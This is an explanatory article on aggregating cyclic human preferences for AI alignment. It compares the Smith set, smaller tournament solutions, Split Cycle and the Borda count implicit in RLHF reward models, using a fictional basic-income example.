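# Aggregating Cyclic Human Preferences for AI Alignment: Smith Sets, Single Winners and Lotteries

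## How consistent individuals produce a majority cycle

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions, preferences and values. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, do part of this work by asking people which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer, then training the model to produce more of what people like. Because people disagree, developers have to combine many judgements into one standard. This is a problem in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

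One of the oldest results in that field is that majority preferences can form a cycle even when every person ranks the options consistently. Most people in a group can prefer A to B, most can prefer B to C, and most can prefer C to A. An instruction to train a model toward whatever most people prefer then selects none of the three options, since each loses to one of the others.

Until recently, few researchers connected this theory with language models. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) urged them to do so in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, a position paper that drew on a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley. They argued that developers who train on feedback from diverse people already aggregate preferences, but opaquely, and would do better to decide openly whose preferences count, in what form people give them and how to combine them.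 In one of their examples, the majority preferences of 23 voters form a cycle over three options, and three well-known voting rules applied to the same ballots each put a different option first. By 2026 there was enough work for Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) to survey in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, and papers such as *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) continue it.

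### From comparisons to a trained model

An annotator, often a paid worker, sees a prompt and two responses side by side and marks the better one. Some interfaces also record how strong the preference is. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-step scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-step scale without ties. But developers commonly reduce these graded answers to a binary choice before training, which discards the strength of the preference. The mark is also purely relative, because the annotator picks one response even if both are wrong or both are excellent.

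For a given prompt and two responses y and y′, the preference probability P(y ≻ y′) is the share of people who prefer y to y′, or equivalently the chance that a randomly chosen annotator does. A majority prefers y when this probability exceeds one half. The majority margin is P(y ≻ y′) minus P(y′ ≻ y). If 68% prefer y and 32% prefer y′, the margin is 0.36. Most of the methods that Halpern and colleagues survey take only these pairwise probabilities as input, so they don't use individuals' full rankings or any other record of which preferences the same person held.

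The model under training assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Researchers call this assignment a policy. The standard way to adjust a policy to human comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages after the comparisons are collected.

The developer first fits a reward model, a learned function r that gives each response a single number. To connect numbers with comparisons, the developer usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model:

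P(y ≻ y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. If the scores are equal, the predicted split is even. With a gap of 1, the predicted share of people who prefer the higher-scoring response is 73%, and with a gap of 2 it is 88%. Fitting the reward model means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

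In the second stage, the developer trains the policy to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started from. The penalty is a constant τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. As τ approaches zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response.

The Bradley–Terry assumption is naturally read as saying that there is one underlying quality, which annotators perceive with some noise. Then 68% means that y is somewhat better and about a third of the annotators misjudged it. This may be close to the truth for a question about arithmetic. For a question about politics or morals, 68% may just as well mean that 68% of people firmly prefer y and the other 32% firmly prefer y′, with nobody making a mistake. If each annotator makes only one comparison,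 the comparisons alone look the same in both cases.

Instead of scoring each response, some methods use a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts which one people prefer. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, stress that the two kinds of model differ in what they can express. If the first response scores above the second and the second above the third, the first must score above the third. A preference model doesn't have this constraint, so its predictions can form a cycle if the population's preferences do.

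### Condorcet's three groups

The example that shows how this can happen goes back to the French thinker Nicolas de Condorcet and his 1785 *Essay on the Application of Analysis to the Probability of Majority Decisions*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives it in its simplest form, with three options, here a, b and c, and a population that divides into equal thirds:

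| Share | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | a | b | c |
| 1/3 | b | c | a |
| 1/3 | c | a | b |

Two thirds of the individuals prefer a to b (the first and last groups), two thirds prefer b to c (the first two groups), and two thirds prefer c to a (the last two groups).

Consistent individuals can produce a majority cycle because the three majorities consist of different people. Any consistent person who prefers a to b and b to c must also prefer a to c, but only the first group holds both of those opinions. In general, if a share p of the population prefers a to b and a share q prefers b to c, the overlap between them must be at least p + q − 1. If both shares are two thirds, the overlap can be as small as one third. Only the people in the overlap must prefer a to c to be consistent. In Condorcet's example they are one third of the population, and everyone else prefers c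 to a.

The same arithmetic limits how large the majorities in a cycle can be. A consistent person can agree with at most two of the three steps in a three-way circle, so the shares of people who agree with each step add up to at most 2, and they cannot all exceed two thirds. Longer circles allow larger majorities. With four steps, the shares can add up to 3, enough for a 75% majority at every step.

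A majority cycle, also called a Condorcet cycle, is a loop of responses in which each beats the next by majority and the last beats the first. Loops can be of any length, but Liu and colleagues prove that a set of responses with a longer loop also contains a loop of three, so it is enough to look for loops of three.

A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each other response in pairwise comparison. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a looser definition that also admits ties.) Condorcet's example has no such winner, because each option loses once. But a cycle can exist alongside a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats each of them with between 51% and 53%. The fourth is a Condorcet winner, so a developer who only needs the top response can ignore the cycle among the other three.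 If no two responses tie, however, the absence of a Condorcet winner does imply a cycle. Every response then loses to at least one other, and because the list is finite, repeatedly moving from a response to one that beats it must eventually lead back to an earlier response, which completes a cycle.

When there is a cycle at the top, a majority prefers some other option to whatever is chosen. Schwartz's *Cycles and Social Choice* describes this as instability, meaning that some members of the group have the power, under majority rule, to replace the choice with something they like more. More comparisons from Condorcet's population would measure the two-thirds majorities more precisely but would not remove the cycle. Real annotators sometimes contradict themselves, which can add more cycles, but everyone in Condorcet's example is consistent. How often cycles occur in practice has to be measured.

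### Five responses to one prompt

Equal thirds are too symmetrical to show most of the differences between ways of resolving a cycle. A less symmetrical case needs a prompt on which people plausibly want different things. *CoVal*, an OpenAI dataset (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), includes one such prompt, "would universal basic income help the us economy?" (A universal basic income is a regular payment to everybody, whatever they earn.) Roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries took part in the study behind the dataset. Each ranked four candidate responses to prompts like this one and rated criteria for a good answer. Several of the criteria for this prompt conflict. One is that the response should give arguments on both sides so that users can reach their own conclusion, and another is that it should take a clear, one-sided stance. Participants on average objected to any hint that poorer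 people are lazy.

Suppose a model produces these five responses. They are fictional, as are the groups that judge them.

| Response | Content |
|---|---|
| y1 | Sets out the arguments for and against, and gives no verdict |
| y2 | Reviews the evidence and ends on a hedged yes: a small payment would probably help |
| y3 | Argues for a plain yes and cites results from pilot schemes |
| y4 | Argues for the same plain yes and cites nothing |
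| y5 | Skips the economics and hints that people who want the payment are lazy |

The annotators fall into three groups. Group A (40%) wants to make up its own mind and likes a response less the harder it pushes, so it ranks the open survey first, the hedged yes second and the blunt verdict last. Group B (32%) wants a verdict with caveats, so it ranks the hedged yes first, then the blunt verdict, then the survey, which it finds of little use without a verdict. Group C (28%) wants a straight answer, so it ranks the blunt verdict first. It prefers the survey to the hedged yes, which it sees as a nudge presented as analysis.

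| Group | Share | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | y1, y2, y3, y4, y5 |
| B | 32% | y2, y3, y4, y1, y5 |
| C | 28% | y3, y4, y1, y2, y5 |

The preference probability for each pair is the combined share of the groups that prefer one response to the other. For instance, groups A and C prefer y1 to y2, so 40 + 28 = 68% of annotators have that preference. Each entry below is the percentage of annotators who prefer the row response to the column response.

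| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 | y5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | – | 68 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| y2 | 32 | – | 72 | 72 | 100 |
| y3 | 60 | 28 | – | 100 | 100 |
| y4 | 60 | 28 | 0 | – | 100 |
| y5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

So 68% of annotators prefer y1 to y2, 72% prefer y2 to y3, and 60% prefer y3 to y1. The margins are 0.36, 0.44 and 0.20. The three shares add up to 2, the maximum possible when every annotator is consistent, because each annotator here agrees with two of the three majority preferences and rejects the third. There is no Condorcet winner, and whichever response a developer chooses, at least 60% of annotators would prefer a particular alternative.

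The example has two more features that Condorcet's lacks. Everybody ranks y5 last, so it is not part of any cycle. Nobody prefers y4 to y3, which makes the same case with evidence, but y4 still belongs to cycles because it beats y1 with 60%, just as y3 does. In one cycle, y1 beats y2, y2 beats y4 and y4 beats y1. In another, which also includes y3, y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3, y3 beats y4 and y4 beats y1.

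The cycle depends on group C, 28% of the annotators, judging the responses in a different but reasonable way. Responses y1, y2 and y3 can be placed on a scale by how firmly they commit to an answer. Group A prefers less commitment and group B likes the middle best, so both judge by distance from an ideal point on that scale. Group C ranks both ends above the middle. If it had ranked y2 above y1, y2 would have beaten y1 with 60%, kept its 72% against y3 and y4, and been the Condorcet winner.

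Scores cannot reproduce this table. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 68% for y1 over y2 requires a score gap of about 0.75, and 72% for y2 over y3 requires about 0.94. The gap between y1 and y3 is then about 1.70, which predicts that about 85% of annotators prefer y1 to y3, but only 40% do. Other scores spread the error differently, but none predicts all three majorities correctly.

### Alignment targets

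The developer still needs an alignment target, which is whatever they train the model toward or judge it against on a given prompt. The target need not be a single best answer. Conitzer and colleagues distinguish rules that return one response, a small number of responses, or a probability distribution over responses.

The simplest training target is a single response. If the developer picks y2, the ideal model gives the hedged yes every time. Conitzer and colleagues sketch a way to train on such a target by simulating a vote among modelled evaluators and using the winning response as an ordinary training example. RLHF's target is instead a score for every response. Scores do more than rank the responses, because the size of the gap between two responses' scores affects how hard training pushes the model from one toward the other.

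A target can also be a set of acceptable responses. The obvious candidate here is the Smith set, the smallest group whose members each beat everything outside it, which contains y1, y2, y3 and y4. This target leaves the choice among those four open, so a model meets it whether it always gives y1 or always gives y4. Conitzer and colleagues suggest another use for a small set of winners, merging them into a single reply that lists several typical answers.

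Finally, the target can be a probability distribution over responses, for example y1 in 40% of conversations, y2 in 32% and y3 in 28%, which gives each group its favourite in proportion to its size. Language models already generate text by random sampling, so this target fits how they work. Conitzer and colleagues see a fairness case for it, because any single answer to a controversial question leaves out considerations that matter to one side, and a model that always gives that answer always leaves out the same ones.

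A developer can try to avoid the choice by offering different people different models. OpenAI, which ran the ranking study that CoVal builds on, partly takes this approach. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) acknowledges that some cultural divides mean no single default will satisfy everyone, and points to personalisation and, perhaps later, several defaults for people with different values. But people who share a default can still disagree about it, and as few as three of them can produce a majority cycle.

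## Set-valued rules: the Smith set and the smaller sets inside it

A developer who wants one default for everybody can leave a majority cycle unbroken by using a set-valued rule. The rule takes people's preferences, returns the responses that remain acceptable, and leaves the choice among them to something else, such as a random draw or the developer's own judgement. Brandt (2010), in *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness*, gives the basic argument for set-valued rules with two people who each prefer a different one of two options. A rule that names a single winner from their preferences alone must favour one of the people or one of the options. Somebody may still have to pick, but the preferences don't justify choosing either option over the other. The three options in Condorcet's equal thirds are in the same position, so a rule that treats all people and all options alike must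 return all three.

### Dominating sets

A set of responses is dominating if every response in it beats every response outside it by majority. The full set is always dominating because no response lies outside it. In the basic-income example, the only other dominating set is {y1, y2, y3, y4}, whose members all beat y5. Removing any of these four leaves a set that is not dominating. For example, {y2, y3, y4} is not dominating because y2 loses to y1.

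Of any two dominating sets, one contains the other. *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* (Brandt and Lederer, 2021) gives a short proof. Suppose neither set contained the other. Then some response x would be only in the first set and some response z only in the second. Every response in a dominating set beats every response outside it, so x would beat z and z would beat x, which is impossible.

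It follows that there is always a smallest non-empty dominating set, called the Smith set after the mathematician John H. Smith. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that response. In the example, it is {y1, y2, y3, y4}.

Researchers have reinvented the Smith set several times, under names including top cycle, Good set and GETCHA. Liu and colleagues, writing about language models, call it the Condorcet winning set, which invites confusion because the term has a different meaning elsewhere in social choice theory. There it means a set where, for each option outside it, a majority of voters prefer at least one member of the set to that option. Such a set can be much smaller than the Smith set, there can be several of them, and the idea is closer to choosing a set that represents different groups. In the example, any two of y1, y2 and y3 form one, because the third loses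 to one of them and the pair also contains an option that beats y4 and y5.

Equivalently, the Smith set consists of exactly those responses from which a chain of majority wins leads to every other response, if a tie counts as a step in either direction. Response y4 loses to y3 but still has a chain to it, because y4 beats y1, y1 beats y2 and y2 beats y3. Response y5 beats nothing, so no chain starts from it.

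The case for treating the Smith set as a minimum requirement is that every response outside it loses to every response inside it, so a developer who picked a response outside the set could switch to any member with majority approval. A rule is Smith-consistent if it never selects a response outside the Smith set. In the example, this requirement is weak because it excludes only y5.

### Finding the Smith set and the tiers below it

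Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, in *Tournament Solutions*, a survey chapter on rules that use only the direction of each majority preference, describe a simple procedure:

1. For each response, count how many others it beats.
2. Put the response or responses with the highest count into a working set.
3. Add every response that some member of the working set fails to beat.
4. Repeat step 3 until there is nothing to add.

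In the example, y2 and y3 have three wins each, y1 and y4 have two each, and y5 has none. The working set starts as {y2, y3}. Response y2 does not beat y1, so y1 joins. Both y2 and y3 beat y4, but y1 does not, so y4 joins on the next pass. All four beat y5, so the procedure stops.

To see why this works, suppose that k responses lie outside the Smith set. Each member of the set beats all k of them, so it has at least k wins. An outsider can beat only other outsiders, so it has at most k − 1 wins. The responses with the most wins therefore belong to the Smith set. Every later addition also belongs to it, because any response that some member fails to beat must also be a member.

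The running time and the number of pairs both grow with the square of the number of responses, n. A thousand responses make about half a million pairs. A computer can process them quickly, but that is a lot of comparisons to ask people to make, so for long lists a developer would probably need a preference model to fill in most of the table.

Standard algorithms for finding strongly connected components give the same answer. A strongly connected component is a group in which a chain of wins leads from any member to any other. If there are no ties, the components can be ranked from top to bottom, and the top one is the Smith set.

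Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, there is exactly one way to split the responses into tiers so that every response beats everything in the tiers below it and each tier is either a single response or a group that forms a cycle. The example has two tiers, {y1, y2, y3, y4} and {y5}. Their earlier case, in which a fourth response narrowly beats each of three that form a cycle, also has two tiers, but with the single response above the cycle. Liu and colleagues give an algorithm for the whole split whose running time grows with n³, although the component-finding algorithms return every tier in one pass of order n². A developer who trains on the tiers can safely push a model from a lower tier toward a higher one, but learns nothing about the order within a tier.

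Without ties, the Smith set has either one member or at least three. If it had two, one would beat the other and everything outside the set, so it would be a smaller dominating set by itself. *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set under Impartial Culture* (Berchenko and Liu, 2026) studies how large the set tends to be when people's rankings are random. It also states that a Smith set of three or more always has a loop of wins that passes through each member exactly once. Here the loop is y1, y2, y3, y4 and back to y1.

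Ties matter because each member of a dominating set must beat every outsider, not just tie with it. Suppose that group A made up 50% of the annotators instead of 40%. Then y1 would still beat y2, but it would tie with y3 and y4. Nothing would beat y1, yet the Smith set would still have four members, since y1 does not beat y3 or y4 and neither of those beats y2. The Schwartz set consists of the members of every group that no outside response beats and that contains no smaller group of the same kind. With group A at 50%, it is {y1}. The Smith and Schwartz sets are the same when there are no ties, which is guaranteed if an odd number of annotators all judge every pair and have to choose. Brandt and Lederer set the Schwartz set aside because it violates some mild conditions on consistency and on resistance to manipulation. There is also a practical reason for caution, since in this example the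 Schwartz set would grow from one response to four if one annotator in a large group A changed sides.

### A response that everybody ranks below another

The Smith set contains y4 even though everybody prefers y3 to it, which makes y4 Pareto-dominated.

This is the Smith set's main defect, and it arises because the set depends only on which response wins each pair. A loss to y3 by 100% counts the same as a loss by 51%, and y4's win over y1 is enough to start a chain of wins that leads back to y3.

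Brandt and Lederer regard the defect as tolerable for two reasons. Unanimous preferences become less likely as the number of voters grows, and the studies of real elections that they cite mostly find a Condorcet winner, in which case the Smith set contains only that option and nothing dominates it. Both reasons apply imperfectly to language models. Elections have a few distinct candidates, while a model can produce any number of responses, including copies of a better response with a source missing or a mistake added. With thousands of annotators, a few stray clicks will usually prevent unanimity, but that doesn't help much. If 98% of annotators prefer the better response to the flawed copy, the copy is about as bad a choice as if all of them did, and the Smith set can contain it just as easily.

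One fix is to delete all Pareto-dominated responses, then find the Smith set of the rest. In the example, this removes y4 and y5 and leaves {y1, y2, y3}. Brandt and Lederer note that majority margins alone are not enough to identify the dominated responses. They count margins in votes, and a lead of four votes may come from four voters who all agree or from five hundred who split 252 to 248. A table of percentages shows unanimity as an entry of 100, but one careless annotator would change that entry to 99 and put y4 back in the set.

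### Four smaller sets

Some rules can also exclude y4 without using percentages. The uncovered set, the minimal covering set, the bipartisan set and the Banks set use only the direction of each majority, as the Smith set does, but have stricter conditions for membership. Their input is a tournament, a complete record of which option beats which, with no ties. McGarvey showed in 1953 that any tournament can arise from people with consistent rankings. For each pair in which a should beat b, the construction, which Brandt and colleagues reproduce, adds two voters who both rank a just above b and disagree about every other pair, so their other preferences cancel out. A rule for tournaments must therefore work for every pattern of wins.

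The uncovered set contains every response that no other response covers. One response covers another if it beats that response and everything that response beats. Response y4 beats y1 and y5, and y3 covers y4 because it beats y4 and both of those. All four of the other responses cover y5. Nothing covers y1, y2 or y3, so these three make up the uncovered set. Equivalently, a response is uncovered if it can reach every other response through a chain of at most two wins. Response y4 fails this test because its shortest chain to y3 takes three wins.

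A Pareto-dominated response is always covered. If everybody prefers y3 to y4, then anyone who prefers y4 to some third response also prefers y3 to it, so y3 must beat whatever y4 beats. Brandt and Geist proved in 2014 that a rule using only majority directions is guaranteed to avoid Pareto-dominated responses exactly when its choices always lie inside the uncovered set.

A weakness of the uncovered set is that a response can owe its place to a win over something that doesn't deserve consideration. Brandt and colleagues have a tournament with five options that shows this. Call them p, q, r, s and t:

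| Option | Beats |
|---|---|
| p | q, r, t |
| q | r, s |
| r | s, t |
| s | p, t |
| t | q |

Here p covers t, and the uncovered set is {p, q, r, s}. Alternative q fails to cover r only because r beats t and q does not, so q covers r once t is removed.

The minimal covering set, which Dutta introduced in 1988, excludes such alternatives. It is the smallest set such that any outsider, if added to the set on its own, would be covered by a member. In the tournament above it is {p, q, s}. In the basic-income example it is {y1, y2, y3}. If y4 is added, y3 covers it, and if y5 is added, all three do. No smaller set works, because any of the three responses would be uncovered if it were added to the other two.

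The bipartisan set is defined by a game in which two players each name a response without seeing the other's choice, and the player whose response wins the majority comparison takes a point from the other. In any tournament there is exactly one optimal way to randomise in this game, and the bipartisan set contains the responses that the optimal player names with positive probability. In the example, that player names y1, y2 and y3 a third of the time each. A player who names y4 against this opponent gains a point against y1 and loses one against y2 or y3, so loses a third of a point on average. Every win in this game is worth one point, however narrow. If each win is instead worth its majority margin, the optimal ways to randomise are called maximal lotteries, which Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) propose as an alignment target in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*.

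The Banks set contains every response that beats all the others in some cycle-free group of responses that cannot be enlarged without creating a cycle. In the example, {y1, y2, y5} is such a group because adding y3 or y4 would create a cycle, so y1 is in the Banks set. The group {y2, y3, y4, y5} has y2 at the top, and {y3, y4, y1, y5} has y3. No such group has y4 at the top, because y3 can be added above y4 in any cycle-free group that y4 heads. The Banks set is therefore also {y1, y2, y3}.

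All four rules agree here, but this is weak evidence for any of them because the example is small and has only y4 to remove. In general, the bipartisan set lies inside the minimal covering set, which lies inside the uncovered set, which lies inside the Smith set. The Banks set also lies inside the uncovered set, but not always inside the minimal covering set. In the tournament with p, q, r, s and t, the Banks set contains r, which the minimal covering set excludes.

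These sets differ more in how long they take to compute than in which responses they contain. Matrix multiplication finds the uncovered set in time of order n^2.38. Linear programming finds the bipartisan set in polynomial time, and an algorithm by Brandt and Fischer extends it to the minimal covering set, also in polynomial time. For the Banks set, deciding whether a given response belongs is NP-complete, even with only five voters, so no known method is fast in every case. But finding one member is easy. The procedure goes through the responses in any order and keeps each one that beats everything kept so far. The last one kept is in the Banks set. If the order is y1 to y5, the procedure keeps only y1 and then y3. This would be enough for a developer who needs only one defensible response, though the result depends on the order.

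### Split Cycle

None of these rules can narrow {y1, y2, y3} any further. Each option in a cycle of three wins once and loses once, so a rule that treats the options alike and uses only the direction of each majority cannot distinguish them. It would also have to use the sizes of the majorities.

Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Split Cycle*, propose a rule that does this. The rule identifies the win or wins with the smallest margin in each cycle, and discards them only after checking every cycle. The remaining wins count as defeats, and the rule returns every undefeated option.

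The example contains three cycles:

| Cycle | Margins, in order | Weakest win |
|---|---|---|
| y1, y2, y3, back to y1 | 0.36, 0.44, 0.20 | y3 over y1 |
| y1, y2, y4, back to y1 | 0.36, 0.44, 0.20 | y4 over y1 |
| y1, y2, y3, y4, back to y1 | 0.36, 0.44, 1.00, 0.20 | y4 over y1 |

Once the wins of y3 and y4 over y1 are discarded, nothing defeats y1. It still defeats y2, which defeats y3 and y4, and every other response defeats y5, so Split Cycle returns {y1}, the open survey of both sides.

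The reasoning behind the rule is that a cycle makes a group's preferences incoherent, and incoherence is a reason to require a larger margin before one option counts as defeating another. The required margin should rise only enough to remove the incoherence. Here, requiring a response to win by more than 0.20 would remove the cycle. Holliday and Pacuit contrast this with the Smith and Schwartz sets, which treat every three-way cycle as a three-way tie, whatever the margins.

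At least one option is always undefeated, because the weakest win in every cycle is discarded and so the defeats cannot form a cycle. Listing every cycle becomes slow when there are many responses, but Holliday and Pacuit give a faster test. If the strength of a chain is the smallest margin in it, then a defeats b exactly when a beats b by more than the strength of the strongest chain from b back to a. For example, y3 beats y1 by 0.20, but the chain from y1 through y2 to y3 has strength 0.36, so y3 does not defeat y1. A standard path-finding algorithm computes all these strengths in time of order n³.

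Split Cycle is Smith-consistent. Every member of the Smith set beats every outsider, and no chain of wins leads from an outsider back to a member, so these wins are never part of a cycle and always count as defeats. The rule also never returns a Pareto-dominated option. A unanimous win could be the weakest in a cycle only if every win in that cycle were unanimous, which would require every voter to have cyclic preferences.

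It can still return several options, for example when all the margins in a cycle are equal, as in Condorcet's original case. It usually narrows a cycle considerably, but it relies on estimates of majority size, which the Smith set does not need. The choice of y1 depends on 60% being a smaller majority than 68% or 72%. With a few dozen annotators, sampling error could easily reverse that order without changing the direction of any majority, and so without changing the Smith set. Choosing y1 also doesn't resolve the complaint that makes cycles difficult, since 60% of annotators would still rather see y3.

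| Rule | Result in the example | Can contain a Pareto-dominated response | Cost for n responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith set | y1, y2, y3, y4 | Yes | Order n² |
| Uncovered set | y1, y2, y3 | No | Order n^2.38 |
| Minimal covering set | y1, y2, y3 | No | Polynomial |
| Bipartisan set | y1, y2, y3 | No | Polynomial |
| Banks set | y1, y2, y3 | No | NP-hard; one member in order n² |
| Split Cycle | y1 | No | Order n³ |

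### Resistance to manipulation

An annotator manipulates a rule by getting a better result from false preferences than from honest ones. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that practically every rule that always names one winner can be manipulated. If there are three or more options, and each can win under some preferences, such a rule is either open to manipulation or makes one person a dictator. The theorem does not cover rules that return sets, an advantage that partly offsets the Smith set's looseness. For these rules, though, it is less obvious what counts as a better result. Someone who ranks y1 above y2 above y3 may have no opinion on whether {y2} is better than {y1, y3}.

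Brandt uses Jerry Kelly's very cautious way of comparing sets. A person prefers one set to another only if they like everything in it at least as much as everything in the other, and like something in it strictly more than something in the other. This suits people who don't know how the final option will be chosen from the set. A rule is Kelly-strategyproof if nobody can get a set they prefer in this sense by misreporting their preferences. The Smith set, the uncovered set, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set are all Kelly-strategyproof, even against groups who coordinate their misreports. Many well-known rules are not, including plurality voting and the Borda count, which scores options by their positions in people's rankings.

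The proof for the Smith, minimal covering and bipartisan sets relies on a property that Brandt calls set-monotonicity, which means that the chosen set stays the same when a voter moves an unchosen option down their ranking. Suppose a voter could lie and get a set they prefer to the honest one. Let m be the option they like least in the new set. Everything in the new set is then at least as good as m to the voter, and everything in the honest set is m or worse. Construct a third ranking that puts m and everything the voter likes more than m on top, in the order the voter falsely reported, and everything else below, in its honest order. The voter can turn the honest ranking into this one by demoting only options outside the honest set, and can turn the false ranking into it by demoting only options outside the new set. The third ranking must therefore produce both the honest set and the new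 set, by set-monotonicity. The two sets are then the same, so the lie cannot have produced a set the voter prefers.

How well this protection works depends on what people know about how the final response is chosen. Suppose group A, which likes the survey y1 best, falsely ranks the hedged yes y2 above it. Then 72% of the reported preferences favour y2 over y1, y2 becomes the Condorcet winner, and the Smith set shrinks from four responses to {y2}. In Kelly's sense group A has gained nothing, because it has given up its favourite. But if group A knows that the model will pick uniformly at random from the set, likes y2 nearly as much as y1 and strongly dislikes the blunt verdict, it is better off with y2 for certain. Anyone can estimate how a deployed model chooses by asking it the same question fifty times, so it is risky to assume that people don't know.

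Brandt and Lederer study a test, which they attribute to Peter Fishburn, that is more demanding because it counts more changes as gains. For example, adding a voter's favourite option to a set counts as a gain even if the set also contains options the voter dislikes. They prove that the Smith set is the only rule that resists manipulation under this test among those that meet three conditions: the result depends only on majority margins, it stays the same if every voter is duplicated, and every possible set is the result under some preferences. Split Cycle meets the three conditions, so it must be open to this kind of manipulation.

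This conflicts directly with the wish to exclude y4. Brandt and Lederer cite a result by Brandt and Geist that no rule using only majority directions can both pass Fishburn's test and always avoid Pareto-dominated options. The smaller sets avoid such options but give up the stronger protection. Deleting Pareto-dominated options before finding the Smith set achieves both, which is possible because this rule uses more information than the directions or the margins.

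All these guarantees assume strict rankings and fail if people may be indifferent between some options. Brandt shows that, with three or more options, every rule that selects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one can then be manipulated, even in Kelly's sense. The proof uses voters who dislike one option and are indifferent among the rest. Such a voter loses nothing by pretending to have a favourite among the rest, and doing so can remove the disliked option from the set. Annotators comparing two similar responses are often indifferent, whether or not the interface lets them say so.

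Paid annotators who judge scattered pairs have little opportunity or reason to do any of this. The results matter more for public consultations about how a model should behave, where organised groups may care about the outcome and can agree on what to report.

### Near-duplicates

A language model can restate the same answer in many ways, so an aggregation rule for responses has to deal with near-duplicates far more often than an election rule does. To deal with them, Brandt and colleagues use the notion of a component, which is a group of options where each option outside the group either beats all of its members or loses to all of them. In the example, y3 and y4 form a component because both beat y1 and y5 and both lose to y2.

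A rule is composition-consistent if it first chooses among components, as though each were a single option, and then chooses the best options within the winning components. In the example, y1, y2 and the pair {y3, y4} form a cycle, so all three components win, and y3 beats y4 within the pair. A composition-consistent rule therefore returns {y1, y2, y3}, as the uncovered, minimal covering, bipartisan and Banks sets all do. These four rules are composition-consistent in general, but the Smith set satisfies only a weaker version. Changes inside a component cannot affect which outside options the Smith set selects, or whether it selects anything from the component, but the Smith set can include a component's inferior members along with its best.

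That matters if the model samples evenly from the set. With {y1, y2, y3} as the target, users would get the blunt yes a third of the time. Adding the inferior copy y4 to the Smith set would raise this to half. With ten more such copies, twelve of the fourteen responses would be a blunt yes, although no annotator had changed their mind.

Split Cycle satisfies independence of clones, which means that removing one of a group of clones never affects whether an option outside the group wins. Holliday and Pacuit count options as clones if no voter ranks anything else between them, which is true of y3 and y4. They also prove that a Split Cycle winner remains a winner when a new option that it beats by majority is added, so generating an extra response that loses to the current choice cannot displace that choice.

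Composition consistency does not fully protect the smaller sets from the effect of duplicate responses, because it removes only inferior copies. Paraphrases of equal quality will tend to split annotators almost evenly, and near-even splits can easily form a cycle. If y3 came in three versions that formed a cycle, all four smaller sets would include all three, and an even draw would then produce the blunt yes three times in five. To prevent this, a developer would have to divide the probability first among groups of similar responses, then among the responses in each group.

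## Single-winner rules and scalar rewards: how they break a cycle

RLHF gives each response one score rather than returning a set, and scores always produce an order, even when majority preferences form a cycle. A developer who fits a reward model therefore resolves every cycle in the data, usually without choosing a rule for this. The rule they end up using is the Borda count, and other single-winner voting rules often give a different winner.

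### The voting rule inside RLHF

The Borda score of a response is the probability that an annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. In the basic-income example, averaging each row of the preference table over the four alternatives gives 0.62 for y1, 0.69 for y2, 0.72 for y3, 0.47 for y4 and 0 for y5. Response y3, the blunt verdict with evidence, has the highest score.

Fitting a reward model reproduces this order under idealised conditions. Annotators must judge every pair equally often, there must be enough of them to reveal the true preference probabilities, and each response must be free to take any score. The fit then minimises

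L(r) = −Σ P(y ≻ y′) log σ(r(y) − r(y′))

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) is the Bradley–Terry prediction for a score gap of t. Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y ≻ z)

where both sums run over every other response z. The right side is y's Borda total, and the left side is the total that the fitted model predicts for it. Now suppose that y has a higher score than y′. The model then predicts a larger share for y than for y′ against any third response, and more than half for y when the two meet. The left side is therefore larger for y, so the right side must be too, which means that the scores and the Borda totals put the responses in the same order.

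Halpern and colleagues give a version of this proof and trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) states the result for RLHF.

Response y5 never wins, so its predicted total would have to be zero, and no finite score achieves that. The usual remedy is to add a small penalty on large scores. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) note in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the penalty guarantees a solution, and the order by Borda score stays the same.

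The fitted scores for the other four responses are about 0.40 for y3, 0.28 for y2, −0.02 for y1 and −0.66 for y4. These scores predict that 53% of annotators prefer y3 to y2 and 57% prefer y2 to y1, but the actual figures are only 28% and 32%. Of the three majorities in the cycle y1, y2, y3, the scores agree with only the smallest, the 60% who prefer y3 to y1. They reverse the 68% majority for y1 over y2 and the 72% majority for y2 over y3.

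The second stage of RLHF can turn a small lead into a decisive one. The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r(y)/τ) and rescales the results to sum to one. The reward gap between y3 and y2 is only 0.13, but training multiplies the odds of y3 against y2 by about 3.6 if τ is 0.1, and by about 360,000 if τ is 0.01.

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability, which is a reasonable rationale. It tends to select a compromise that no group strongly opposes over a response that only a narrow majority supports. They also report the classic criticism that Borda favours bland responses over distinctive ones.

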